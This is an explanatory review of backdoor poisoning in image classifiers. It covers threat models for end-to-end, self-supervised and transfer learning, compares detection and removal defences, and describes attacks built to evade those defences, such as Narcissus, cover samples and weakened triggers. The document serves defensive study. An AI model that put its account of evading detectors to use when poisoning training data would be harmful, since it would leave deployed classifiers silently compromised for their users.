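# Threat models for backdoor defence in end-to-end, self-supervised and transfer learning

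## What is a backdoor, and what does a defender's threat model state?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. On every other input the model behaves like a model without a backdoor, which is why ordinary accuracy tests miss it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering some of the training examples, by taking over the training, or by editing the finished model. Researchers have worked on the problem since 2017, mostly with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on proposed defences.

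A defence paper normally sets out a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do and what the defender holds, knows and wants. The threat model is easy to skip, but it largely determines which problem the defence solves. Two papers can both report excellent detection but solve different problems, because one defender had the training data and the other had only a finished model.

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They trained a model to sort US road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, but to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit. When the sticker was a yellow square, the model classified 90.3% of the altered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. They also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and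 the model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. A user who tests such a model on held-out photographs sees only a 0.7 percentage point loss in accuracy, because none of those photographs has a sticker on it.

### Poisoned samples and their labels

Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by pasting the sticker onto training images and changing their labels. Each altered example is called a poisoned sample. The target class is the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, here "speed limit". In symbols, a training example is a pair (x, y) of an image and its label, T is the function that adds the trigger, and t is the target class.

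In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes an image x from some other class and adds the pair (T(x), t) to the data, such as a stop sign with a sticker, labelled "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. A human checker sees a correctly labelled speed-limit sign, though it may look slightly odd. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples but are more realistic, because an attacker often cannot control the labelling. Its example is malware classification, where anyone can submit a file but the labels come from antivirus signatures. Most of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed had nevertheless been tested only against dirty-label attacks.

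A trigger can be a sticker, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists faint patterns blended over the whole picture, natural accessories such as glasses, and slight geometric warps. Some attacks generate a different trigger for each input, which makes them harder to detect by looking for one recurring pattern.

The poison ratio is the poisoned share of either the whole training set or the target class, depending on the paper. If a training set has 10,000 road-sign images, 1,000 of them are labelled "speed limit", and 200 of those 1,000 are poisoned, the poison ratio is 2% of the whole set and 20% of the target class. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, give most of their ratios as shares of the whole set, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, poison 20% of the target class in their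 main comparison of earlier defences. With ten classes of equal size, 20% of the whole set is ten times as much poison as 20% of the target class, and the gap widens with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 image classes, poisoning every image of one class gives a ratio of only 1% of the whole set, as Abad and colleagues point out.

### Four measures

Two of the usual measures count training examples. Suppose a detection method checks the 10,000 road-sign images and flags 288, of which 190 are poisoned and 98 are clean.

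The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of poisoned samples that the method flags, here 190 of 200, or 95%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags, here 98 of 9,800, or 1%. Because clean samples far outnumber poisoned ones, even a 1% false alarm rate means that about a third of the flagged samples are clean.

The other two measures describe the resulting model. The defender throws out the 288 flagged images, trains a classifier on the remaining 9,712 (ten of them still poisoned) and tests it on 1,000 new photographs, 100 from each of ten classes. If the model labels 930 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. To measure the attack success rate, the defender puts the sticker on the 900 test photographs that do not show speed limits. If the model classifies 45 of them as speed limits, the attack success rate is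 5%.

The choice of those 900 affects the attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class, while Abbasi and colleagues average over all test inputs. A perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 0% by the first formula and, with ten classes of equal size, 10% by the second. So a reported rate of 10% may or may not mean that no backdoor is left, and a reader has to check which images were counted.

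A high detection rate is also a poor guide to the attack success rate, which depends, at least for efficient attacks, on the number of poisoned samples that remain. Pan and colleagues used a BadNets-style patch to poison 2,500 images, or 5%, of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small images in ten classes. An older method called Spectral Signatures detected 95.6% of the poisoned images but left 109 in place, and a model trained on the filtered data still classified 48.4% of triggered images as the target class. Another method detected 99.0%, and the attack success rate fell to 3.4%. They found that somewhat more than 30 remaining poisoned samples were enough to keep the attack success rate above 30%.

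A defence evaluation must report clean accuracy as well as attack success rate, because a defence can stop any attack by making the classifier useless. Papers often omit clean accuracy. In the review by Abad and colleagues, about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences reported attack success rate, but only about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

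### Three ways to train a road-sign classifier

A road authority that wants a classifier for its own signs has roughly three options, and the attacker's openings differ between them.

The authority can train from scratch, which the literature calls end-to-end supervised learning. It collects photographs and has people label them. It then starts from a network with random parameters θ and adjusts these step by step to reduce the total loss, Σ L(f(xᵢ | θ), yᵢ), where L grows as the prediction for image xᵢ gets further from its label yᵢ. Everything the classifier learns about signs, including any backdoor, comes from that one labelled set.

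Because labels cost money and dashboard-camera images cost almost nothing, in self-supervised adaptation the authority first gathers many unlabelled images and trains an encoder on them. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that represents the input. Without labels, the training signal comes from the images themselves. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping, and adjusts the encoder so that their embeddings move closer together and those of other images move away. A masked autoencoder hides part of each image and trains the encoder, along with a second network, to restore the missing pixels. With either method, similar images tend to get similar embeddings. The authority then needs only a small labelled set to fit a classification head, the last layer or layers, on top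 of the encoder. If g is the encoder and f is the head, the classifier computes f(g(x)) for an input x.

The remaining option is transfer learning, which means downloading a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a labelled set for the new task. Full fine-tuning updates every layer, so the embeddings change. Head-only fine-tuning freezes the encoder and trains just the head, so each photograph keeps the same embedding, and training needs much less computation. Gu and colleagues used head-only fine-tuning on their US sign model. They kept its convolutional layers, which extract visual features, widened the output from three classes to five, and retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker.

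The last two pipelines are less distinct than their names suggest. Zhang and colleagues define their transfer-learning setting as self-supervised pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning, which also fairly describes self-supervised adaptation. The two differ in who did the pretraining. If the road authority did it, the authority still has the unlabelled photographs and can search them. If a stranger did it, the authority has the encoder but doesn't know what went into it.

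### The three-case scheme

Pan and colleagues define a threat model for each of the three pipelines, numbered Case 0, Case 1 and Case 2. In all three, the attacker poisons data, and the defender aims to find and remove the poisoned samples.

| Case | Where the poison enters | What the defender holds | What the scheme takes as clean, besides the reference set | What the defender must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
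| 0: end-to-end supervised learning | The labelled training set | The poisoned labelled set and the learning algorithm | Nothing | Poisoned samples in the labelled training set |
| 1: self-supervised adaptation | The unlabelled pretraining set | The unlabelled data, the fine-tuning data and both algorithms | The fine-tuning data | Poisoned samples in the unlabelled set |
| 2: transfer learning | The labelled fine-tuning set | The pretrained model, the whole fine-tuning set and the fine-tuning algorithm | The pretrained model (implied) | Poisoned samples in the fine-tuning set |

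The fine-tuning data are clean in Case 1 because the attacker has no access to the downstream task. Pan and colleagues adopted this assumption from earlier papers on attacks. It is plausible when the attacker has scattered altered pictures on the web and the road authority has labelled its own small set, but much less plausible when the same supplier provided both sets.

In Case 2 the authors assume, without saying so, that the pretrained model is clean. They poison only the fine-tuning set, and their experiments use pretrained weights from a public library. The scheme does not cover a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor, like the US sign model above. It also does not cover models trained on images paired with text, which the authors exclude from Case 1 because such training needs the text as supervision.

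One of the two assumptions common to all three cases is that the attacker can poison at most half of the training dataset. This limit applies to the dataset as a whole, not to each class, so poisoned images can still outnumber genuine ones within a class. Suppose an attacker copies 2,000 images of other signs, adds stickers to them, and inserts the copies into the 10,000 road-sign images with the label "speed limit". The poisoned share is far below half, but the copies outnumber the genuine speed-limit images by two to one. Any method that looks for outliers within a class then risks flagging the genuine images. The ASSET detection method relies on the limit when it chooses its cut-off, because it sets aside the most suspicious half of the data and treats the rest as clean.

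The other shared assumption is a clean reference set, a small set of examples that the defender trusts to be free of poison. Pan and colleagues, who call it a base set, count it as an advance that theirs needs no labels, since a competing method required at least 2,000 labelled clean samples. In their experiments, the set held 1,000 images drawn at random from the benchmark's test set. They suggest that a defender could obtain one in practice by manual inspection or automatic screening. Manual inspection would probably work for stickers on stop signs, but it is harder to see how it would work against a clean-label attack with an invisible trigger, which is designed so that a human inspector finds nothing wrong.

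### What the defender can read, trust and afford

Papers usually classify defenders by access. A white-box defender can inspect the model and its training, a black-box defender can only send inputs and look at the outputs, and a grey-box defender has access somewhere in between. These labels don't specify how much of this information the defender can trust, or how much computing power the defender has to act on it, but papers often include those assumptions under the same labels. Abad and colleagues describe a white-box defender who has the weights, the training procedure and the data but doesn't know whether the data are poisoned, and a black-box defender who sees only outputs. They also assume, as is standard in the literature, that every defender has a clean holdout set, so even the black-box defender has some data to trust.

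A defender can read a whole dataset without knowing which parts to trust. For example, the road authority can open all 10,000 of its images and still not know which 200 are poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues list their defender's constraints with unusual care. The defender is an ordinary user with a downloaded encoder and a labelled dataset, who can open, analyse and modify both but cannot access the pretraining data. The encoder, the dataset, both or neither may be poisoned, so the user trusts neither, and has no clean dataset large enough for comparison. The defence may run for a relatively long time, but the user's hardware often cannot compute gradients for the whole network, which are needed to train every layer. A method that begins by training a full model from scratch on the suspicious data is therefore useless here, even though the user can inspect every image.

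Other recent papers start from quite different combinations:

- In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the defender has the same distrust and a much freer hand. It controls the whole training process, has no additional samples and does not know whether the dataset is poisoned.
- The defender in *ArcGen* (2025) can send inputs to a finished model and see the probability it gives each class, nothing more. But it knows the overall distribution of the training data, and it trains its own benign and backdoored models for comparison. Little access does not mean little work. NIST warns that an earlier method built on comparison models needed thousands of them.
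- *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) concerns a defender with no data of any kind, clean or poisoned. It knows the architecture and the dimensions of the model's head, and it can feed the head inputs and read the raw class scores, without seeing parameters or gradients.
- An outside auditor of audio models in *STEP* (2026) gets a single predicted label per query, with no confidence score, and may not retrain or alter anything.

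These threat models can't really be ranked from weak to strong, because the *ArcGen* defender sees far less of the model than the user in Zhang and colleagues does, but has the resources to do far more training.

### Four defence tasks

Papers also use "detection" for tasks with different inputs and outputs. Abbasi and colleagues, for instance, define it as deciding whether a delivered dataset or checkpoint (a saved model) contains a backdoor, which combines two of these tasks.

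Finding poisoned samples means identifying the bad examples in a dataset. This is the task in all three cases of the scheme above, and the detection rate and false alarm rate defined earlier apply to it. The road authority ends up with a list of images to delete. It needs access to the data to do this, so it cannot check the pretraining set of a model it has downloaded.

Judging a model means deciding whether a finished classifier is backdoored. *ArcGen* gives a yes-or-no answer, and the head-probing method also tries to identify the target class. Detection rates in such papers count models, so a rate of 95% means that the method recognised 95 of every 100 backdoored classifiers in a test collection. It does not measure how many poisoned images were found. One common approach is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small input change that would act as a trigger. If one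 small patch makes the model classify nearly every sign as a speed limit, something is wrong with the model. NIST notes that such methods generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern. A bad verdict may be enough for a customer to reject a downloaded model, but someone who trained the model on their own photographs still has to find out which of them to remove.

The defender can also leave the model unchanged and try to catch triggered inputs during use, when the cars are already on the road. One family of detectors corrupts each incoming image in controlled ways and checks how consistent the prediction stays. Zhang and colleagues leave inference-time defences out of their main analysis because these can multiply the processing required by up to a hundred and because the classifier remains compromised. The auditor in *STEP* is not allowed to modify the model, and so cannot repair it.

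Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works. NIST lists pruning (deleting some of the network's units), retraining and fine-tuning as ways to do it. Defences that intervene during training, like the one with decoy shortcuts, try to keep the backdoor from forming. Both approaches are judged by attack success rate and clean accuracy, and lowering the first can sharply reduce the second. When Abad and colleagues tested several kinds of defence on ImageNet-1K, a benchmark with more than a million images in 1,000 classes, only one defence brought the attack success rate close to zero and kept the classifier usable. The others either left the backdoor working or drove clean accuracy towards zero.

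## What can a defender detect when it has all the labelled data and trains from scratch?

Of the three defenders, a road authority that trains from scratch is the best placed to find poisoned samples, because it holds all the data that a backdoor could have come from. It can train a throwaway model on the suspect images, let any backdoor form, and then measure where each of the 10,000 examples lies in the embedding space, how confident the model's prediction is, and how quickly the model learned the label. If the poisoned samples stand out on one of these measures, the authority deletes them and trains a second model on the rest.

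The labels sort the data into classes, so the authority can compare a speed-limit sign with other speed-limit signs rather than with the whole dataset. They also let the authority compute a loss for every example and record it after each epoch (one pass through the training data).

Access to all the labelled data and control of training do not by themselves reveal which samples are poisoned. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detection is ill-defined until the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Every method therefore looks for a particular difference between poisoned and clean samples, and an attacker who avoids that difference can evade detection.

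### Outliers among the embeddings

A model that responds to a trigger has to represent the trigger somewhere, and the embeddings are an obvious place to look. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a method at a time when, by their account, no effective defence existed. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models of program code. It runs as follows:

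1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take the n examples that share one label, compute their embeddings R(x₁), …, R(xₙ), and average these to get the mean R̂.
3. Subtract R̂ from each embedding and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction in which the embeddings of this class spread out most.
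5. Give each example the score sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, in a number set by the assumed poison ratio, and repeat for the other labels.

Suppose the "speed limit" class has 800 genuine images, which all lie at 0 along v, and 200 poisoned images of stop signs with stickers, which all lie at 10. The mean is 2, so each genuine image scores (0 − 2)² = 4 and each poisoned image scores (10 − 2)² = 64. Removing the highest-scoring images therefore removes the poisoned ones. But if the class has 1,000 genuine images and 2,000 poisoned ones, the mean is about 6.7. The genuine images then score about 44 and the poisoned ones about 11, so the method removes the genuine images first.

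In the 2018 experiments, the method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned samples. Models retrained on the remaining data misclassified triggered images at a rate within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data. Tran and colleagues suggested that these signatures present something of a barrier to designing backdoor attacks, but later tests were less encouraging.

The sixth step is a weak point, because a real defender doesn't know the poison ratio. In the BadNets test by Pan and colleagues, the method had the correct ratio but still missed 109 of the 2,500 poisoned images, enough for a working backdoor. It missed them even though the published rates imply that it flagged about 3,750 images, one and a half times the number poisoned, including about 1,360 clean ones. The same rule did much worse on WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. The method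 flagged about 7,500 images, of which 32 were poisoned.

Later methods compare embeddings in other ways. SPECTRE uses clean samples to learn how embeddings normally vary, then rescales them so that ordinary variation, such as the difference between day and night photographs, no longer hides the poison. It still needs an estimate of the poison ratio. Beatrix uses products of pairs of features, collected in a Gram matrix, to measure which features tend to be active together. Two groups of images can differ in this respect even when their average embeddings are the same. Beatrix flags images whose feature combinations look unlike those of clean samples.

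Activation clustering needs neither clean data nor an exact ratio. It takes the activations of a hidden layer, often the last, and splits each class into two clusters (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*). It then decides whether the class really contains two groups, using a criterion such as the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other. However, unpoisoned classes can also contain two groups. When Pan and colleagues ran the method on the BadNets data, it flagged 40.1% of the clean images, and the clean accuracy of the retrained model dropped from 93.4% to 76.9%.

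### Stable outputs, early losses and deliberate confusion

STRIP tests how stable a prediction is, without using embeddings. It blends the suspect image with several clean images and measures the entropy of each resulting prediction, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the model gives class k. A stop sign blended with a yield sign should produce an uncertain prediction, which has high entropy. If the sticker survives the blending and the model still predicts "speed limit" with high confidence, the entropy stays low and STRIP flags the image. STRIP was designed for inputs that arrive while a model is in use, but a defender can also run it on training images. It requires some clean images and a trigger that still works after blending, which may be true of a sticker but probably not of a faint overlay.

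Anti-backdoor learning looks for poisoned samples among those the model learns first. Recognising a speed-limit sign in rain, at an angle or half hidden by a branch takes many epochs, but "yellow square means speed limit" is a simple rule that every poisoned sample repeats, so the poisoned samples should reach a low loss sooner. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as picking out the samples with the lowest losses after ten epochs. This step, which uses no clean data, was originally the first stage of a training procedure that then makes the model unlearn those samples, but other researchers have used it as a detector.

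In all of these methods, the defender trains normally and then examines the result. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) argues that this approach is limited, and proposes changing the training so that poisoned samples have to behave differently. Its method, confusion training, gives random labels to a small set of clean images and trains a model on a weighted mixture of these and the suspect data. The suspect data contain genuine stop signs labelled "stop", while the clean set contains stop signs labelled "yield", "speed limit" and so on, so the model can't learn a consistent rule for stop signs. It can still learn the rule about stickers, because no image in the clean set has a sticker. After training, the defender flags the samples whose given labels the model still predicts.

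This works only if the random labels destroy the link between genuine features and labels but not the link between trigger and target class. Pan and colleagues found that the method also depends heavily on how the two parts of the mixture are weighted.

### Seven methods against seven attacks

Pan and colleagues (2023) ran the most useful side-by-side test of these methods. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. Four of their attacks use wrong labels: BadNets, WaNet, Blended (a faint picture laid over the whole image) and ISSBA (a different invisible pattern for each image). The label-consistent attack, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus are clean-label attacks. The table gives detection rates in per cent and poison ratios as a share of the whole training set.

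| Method | BadNets 5% | Blended 5% | WaNet 10% | ISSBA 1% | Label-consistent 1% | Sleeper Agent 1% | Narcissus 0.05% | Average | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 25.4 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 68.8 | 100 | 63.4 | 0 | 40.0 | 6.4 |
| Activation clustering | 90.5 | 65.4 | 8.3 | 11.0 | 91.2 | 75.6 | 0 | 48.9 | 32.0 |
| Spectral signatures | 95.6 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 80.2 | 87.6 | 0 | 51.9 | 3.6 |
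| Anti-backdoor learning | 85.4 | 93.4 | 28.1 | 55.2 | 87.2 | 73.4 | 0 | 60.4 | 3.2 |
| SPECTRE | 96.9 | 99.8 | 1.0 | 80.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 0 | 68.2 | 3.1 |
| Beatrix | 93.8 | 67.9 | 82.2 | 73.4 | 91.2 | 69.8 | 12.0 | 70.4 | 1.5 |
| Confusion training | 99.0 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 95.2 | 0 | 83.5 | 5.0 |

Most of the methods perform very differently from one attack to another, which is not visible in the averages. STRIP found every label-consistent sample but only 5% of the WaNet samples. Spectral signatures worked almost perfectly on Blended but found nothing on ISSBA. An authority that had tested its detector on one attack would therefore have learned very little about how well it works on another. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude that dataset filters work on many patch-style triggers with wrong labels, while classical defences struggle with triggers that change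 from sample to sample.

Confusion training is the exception. It found at least 95% of the poisoned images in six of the seven attacks, but it also wrongly flagged about one clean image in twenty. It may have been at a disadvantage, because it got only half the clean samples it needs according to the paper.

In the SPECTRE row, the paper reports 99.8% detection on the label-consistent attack, which would leave one poisoned image out of 500, and yet a 100% attack success rate for the retrained model. One of those numbers is probably wrong. The paper also compares older methods with its own detector, ASSET, and several of the paper's authors helped create Narcissus, the attack that the older methods fail on.

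### Why Narcissus gets through

Narcissus poisons 25 images, which is 0.05% of the whole set and 0.5% of the target class. All 25 keep their correct labels, and the added noise is too faint for a person to notice. Without a defence, the model assigned 99.7% of triggered images to the target class. Six of the seven methods found none of the poisoned images. Beatrix found three, and the attack success rate after retraining was still 90.4%.

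The attack uses noise rather than an arbitrary mark such as a yellow square, and optimises it until it acts as a feature of the target class, as robust as the features that define the class. The model then treats a poisoned speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign with stronger class features. That would explain why embedding-based methods find no second group in the class.

It also breaks the assumption behind anti-backdoor learning. Gao and colleagues recorded losses over 400 epochs and found that the Narcissus samples always had a higher loss than the clean ones, so a detector that selects low-loss samples picks the wrong images. Confusion training fails for a related reason. Its random labels are meant to disrupt the genuine features and leave the trigger intact, but here the two are entangled, so the labels disrupt both. When Gao and colleagues repeated the test, confusion training found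 three of the 25 Narcissus samples (12%), hardly better than the zero in the earlier comparison.

### More poison is not always easier to find

In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the BadNets trigger and varied the amount of poison. The table shows how many poisoned images each method left in the training set.

| Poisoned images (share of whole set) | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Beatrix | Activation clustering | Anti-backdoor learning | STRIP | Confusion training |
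|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.05%) | 25 | 23 | 13 | 22 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| 500 (1%) | 37 | 23 | 13 | 416 | 32 | 446 | 0 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 109 | 109 | 155 | 238 | 365 | 1,866 | 20 |
| 10,000 (20%) | 817 | 170 | 113 | 1,086 | 4,590 | 330 | 16 |
| 25,000 (50%) | 7,963 | 158 | 264 | 774 | 1,944 | 1,001 | 25,000 |

The paper concludes that most methods work better at small poison ratios and fail as the ratio grows. It suggests that more poison moves the overall distribution of features closer to that of the poisoned samples, which makes the two harder to separate. The conclusion holds for the number of poisoned images left behind, but not for all detection rates. Activation clustering improves from 17% at a 1% ratio to 97% at a 50% ratio, where SPECTRE reaches 99.4%. Even then, SPECTRE misses 158 of the 25,000 poisoned images, about five times the thirty or so that kept a backdoor working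 in these experiments.

Confusion training fails when too many images are poisoned. With the BadNets trigger, it missed only 16 of 10,000 poisoned images but all 25,000 when the number rose to that level. With the Blended trigger, it missed 3,659 of 10,000. Pan and colleagues attribute the failures to settings that the method's inventors tuned on small poison ratios and then fixed. A defender could retune them, but would have to guess how much poison to expect.

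The top row of the table also shows the limits of judging a defence by how many poisoned images remain. If a defence fails only when more than 30 remain, no method can fail when the attacker adds just 25, even if it finds none of them. That threshold may be reasonable for BadNets, but it clearly isn't for Narcissus, which reached a 99.7% attack success rate with 25 images. The number of poisoned images a filter can safely miss depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know.

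### Attacks on latent separability

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in a model's embeddings. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this assumption held across a diverse set of existing attacks, then built attacks for which it fails.

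Some attacks try to stop the model from treating the trigger as overwhelming evidence. They include cover samples, which are training images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the model learns to weigh the trigger against the rest of the image. The trigger also varies across the training images and is weaker in them than in the images the attacker uses later. As a result, the poisoned samples don't share one strong signal that would separate their embeddings from those of clean samples. Gao and colleagues report that such attacks have evaded spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering.

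The attacker gives up some reliability to avoid detection. When Gao and colleagues reproduced one of these attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.3% of the whole dataset and using another 0.3% as cover samples, it succeeded 73.8% of the time. In the same paper, an ordinary Blended attack with a 1% poisoning ratio reached 99.8%. Most attackers would probably accept the lower success rate if they would otherwise be detected.

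Guo and colleagues show that cover samples also delay the learning of the backdoor, because they give the model contradictory examples of what the trigger means. The model then learns the clean samples first, so the low early losses that anti-backdoor learning relies on come from clean images. Cover samples therefore undermine detectors based on early losses as well as those based on embeddings. Confusion training was more robust, finding 93.5% of the poisoned samples with a false alarm rate of 4.9% in the test by Gao and colleagues.

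Even without such an attack, a defender can't always depend on separability. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* plots BadNets samples in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the poisoned and clean images are heavily mixed. Pan and colleagues plotted the same kind of attack on the same kind of model and got groups that overlap much less. One such plot is weak evidence either way, because both plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and the training settings differ.

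### Telltale: the whole loss curve, without clean data

Anti-backdoor learning uses each sample's loss at one point early in training, while Telltale (Gao et al., NDSS 2025) uses how that loss changes over many epochs. Gao and colleagues designed Telltale for a company that buys training images from many contributors and wants to clean the collection once before reselling it. The company can train models on the data but has no examples it knows are clean.

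The defender first trains a classifier in the ordinary way and records each sample's loss after every epoch, which produces a loss curve for each image. Telltale then discards the part of each curve before the model converges, which it identifies by a plateau in the validation loss. Telltale reports that poisoned and clean curves differ more clearly after that point. A small neural network compresses the rest of each curve into a shorter series, which removes some of the noise. A Fourier transform then converts the series into frequencies, which describe how strongly and how quickly the loss fluctuates rather than how high it is. Finally, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups the samples by density. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, so it can return a single group on a clean dataset.

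Each of these steps seems to matter. Without the Fourier transform, detection of an ordinary backdoor fell to 83.3% and the false alarm rate rose to 40.1%. An algorithm that always makes two clusters, used in place of DBSCAN, flagged about half of a clean dataset.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Telltale detected 99.9% of BadNets samples, 99.8% of Blended, 97.3% of WaNet and 97.2% of ISSBA, and never flagged more than 0.23% of the clean images. Poisoned samples made up 1% of the whole set, or 5% for WaNet. Of the 67 WaNet samples it missed, 40 were harmless because the backdoored model didn't assign them to the target class anyway.

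The more striking result is on Narcissus, where Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned samples (96%, though a chart in the same paper gives 95.52%). On CIFAR-10, its false alarm rate of 0.61% means throwing out about 300 clean images to catch those 24. That is a small loss from a set of 50,000. The false alarms would be a problem only for someone who wanted to accuse the contributors of the flagged images.

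Telltale also handled a partial backdoor, which responds to the trigger only in images from one chosen source class. For example, a sticker might make the model read stop signs as speed limits but have no effect on yield signs. Poisoned samples often have higher losses than clean ones under this attack, so anti-backdoor learning fails again. Telltale found 97.4% of the poisoned samples, with a false alarm rate of 0.31%. Against the attack on latent separability described above, it found 95.3%, with 2.0% false alarms. Because every kind of training has a loss, the method also works on tasks without classes. In a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, it found all the poisoned samples.

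Gao and colleagues also ran their detectors on a dataset with no poison in it, which is what most defenders will have. Telltale flagged 1.2% of the images and confusion training flagged 6.6%. They are also sharply critical of ASSET on this point.

All of these results come from the paper that introduced Telltale, and they don't show that the problem is solved. The Narcissus test trained for 400 epochs on batches of only four images, which is slow and unusual, and it isn't clear how far the result depends on that. More importantly, the adaptive attack the paper tried hides poison in the embeddings, which Telltale doesn't examine. The paper didn't test an attacker who knows about the loss curves and tries to imitate those of clean data. That test matters because spectral signatures also seemed to stop attackers until someone designed an attack to evade them.

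### Training a clean model on poisoned data

The defender may not need to know which images are poisoned if it ends up with a good classifier. Much recent work is on defences that operate during training and are designed to produce such a classifier directly.

Guo and colleagues sort earlier defences into two groups. The first, like anti-backdoor learning, assumes that a model learns the backdoor early in training. The second assumes that a backdoor depends on wrong labels, so it first trains the encoder without labels. This works against wrongly labelled poison but not against clean-label attacks, which place the trigger on genuine images of the target class. The encoder then learns the trigger together with the class.

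Their own method, published in September 2025, combines a test for weak backdoors with one for strong backdoors. It averages the embeddings of about ten clean images per class into a prototype for that class. During training, the model uses only images whose nearest prototype matches their label, and an optimal-transport calculation keeps it from assigning every image to the same class. This catches weak backdoors because a model that has learned the real classes first will place a stop sign with a sticker near the stop-sign prototype, which doesn't match the image's speed-limit label. A strong backdoor would evade this test by moving the image to the speed-limit prototype, so a second component measures how far each image lies from the clean examples and makes the model unlearn the distant ones. Across three benchmark attacks, clean accuracy stayed above 90% and the attack success rate below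 10%, whereas at least one attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against each competing defence. Training took about 15% longer than usual.

The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, from August 2026, needs no clean images. It adds a shallow side branch that runs straight from the network's input to its final classifier. The branch is too small to learn much about real objects but can easily learn a trigger such as a sticker, so it absorbs the backdoor first. Extra loss terms then push the side branch and the main network to disagree in both features and predictions, and keep each learning in its own direction. After training, the defender removes the side branch.

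The branch offers little protection without those extra terms. In a test with five attacks, the average attack success rate was 90.8% with the branch alone and 0.5% with all four terms in place. In the main experiments, with ten attacks, the success rate mostly fell to around 1% or below. Narcissus was one of the ten, but the default poison ratio was 10%, far more than the 0.05% that made the attack so hard to find in the earlier tests. According to the paper, a shallow branch may fail to capture triggers with more complex meaning.

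The 2026 experiments show most clearly that a defence can greatly reduce accuracy even on clean data. On a clean copy of CIFAR-10, a model trained without a defence reached 91.2% accuracy. Anti-backdoor learning reduced this to 70.4%, because it treats some training images as poisoned whether or not any are. A defence from the second group, which begins without labels, reached 70.1%. The side-branch method kept 90.4%, so a defender who only suspects the data could use it at little risk. However, it doesn't list the poisoned images, so the company that wants to clean a collection before selling it would still have to find them.

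## What changes when the poisoned pretraining data have no labels?

Detectors for labelled data depend heavily on the labels. Some compare images that share a label, such as speed-limit signs, and others check how quickly a model learns each image's label. A road authority that pretrains an encoder on a million unlabelled dashboard-camera images can open every file, but it has no labels to use in these checks. It also can't find poisoned samples by looking for wrong labels, because each one is only an image with something added to it.

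### How an encoder learns from pictures alone

SimCLR, a contrastive method, randomly crops, flips and recolours each image to make its two altered copies. If z and z′ are the embeddings of the copies, the loss for that image is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over z′ and the copies of all the other images in the batch, and the constant τ controls how strongly the closest wrong matches count. The loss is low when two copies of one image lie closer to each other than to copies of other images. BYOL, a related method, pulls matching copies together without comparing them with other images.

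This loss does not use class labels, but cropped and recoloured stop signs look much alike, so their embeddings end up near each other.

A masked autoencoder doesn't compare copies at all. Its loss depends on how well the network restores the hidden pixels.

### How the backdoor reaches a classifier with clean labels

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the unlabelled images alone. They used ImageNet-100, a 100-class benchmark with about 127,000 training images, and pasted a small coloured square onto half the images of one category, such as Rottweilers. This altered about 650 images, or 0.5% of the set. They pretrained an encoder on the poisoned set, then fitted a linear classifier to a small labelled set in which no image had the square.

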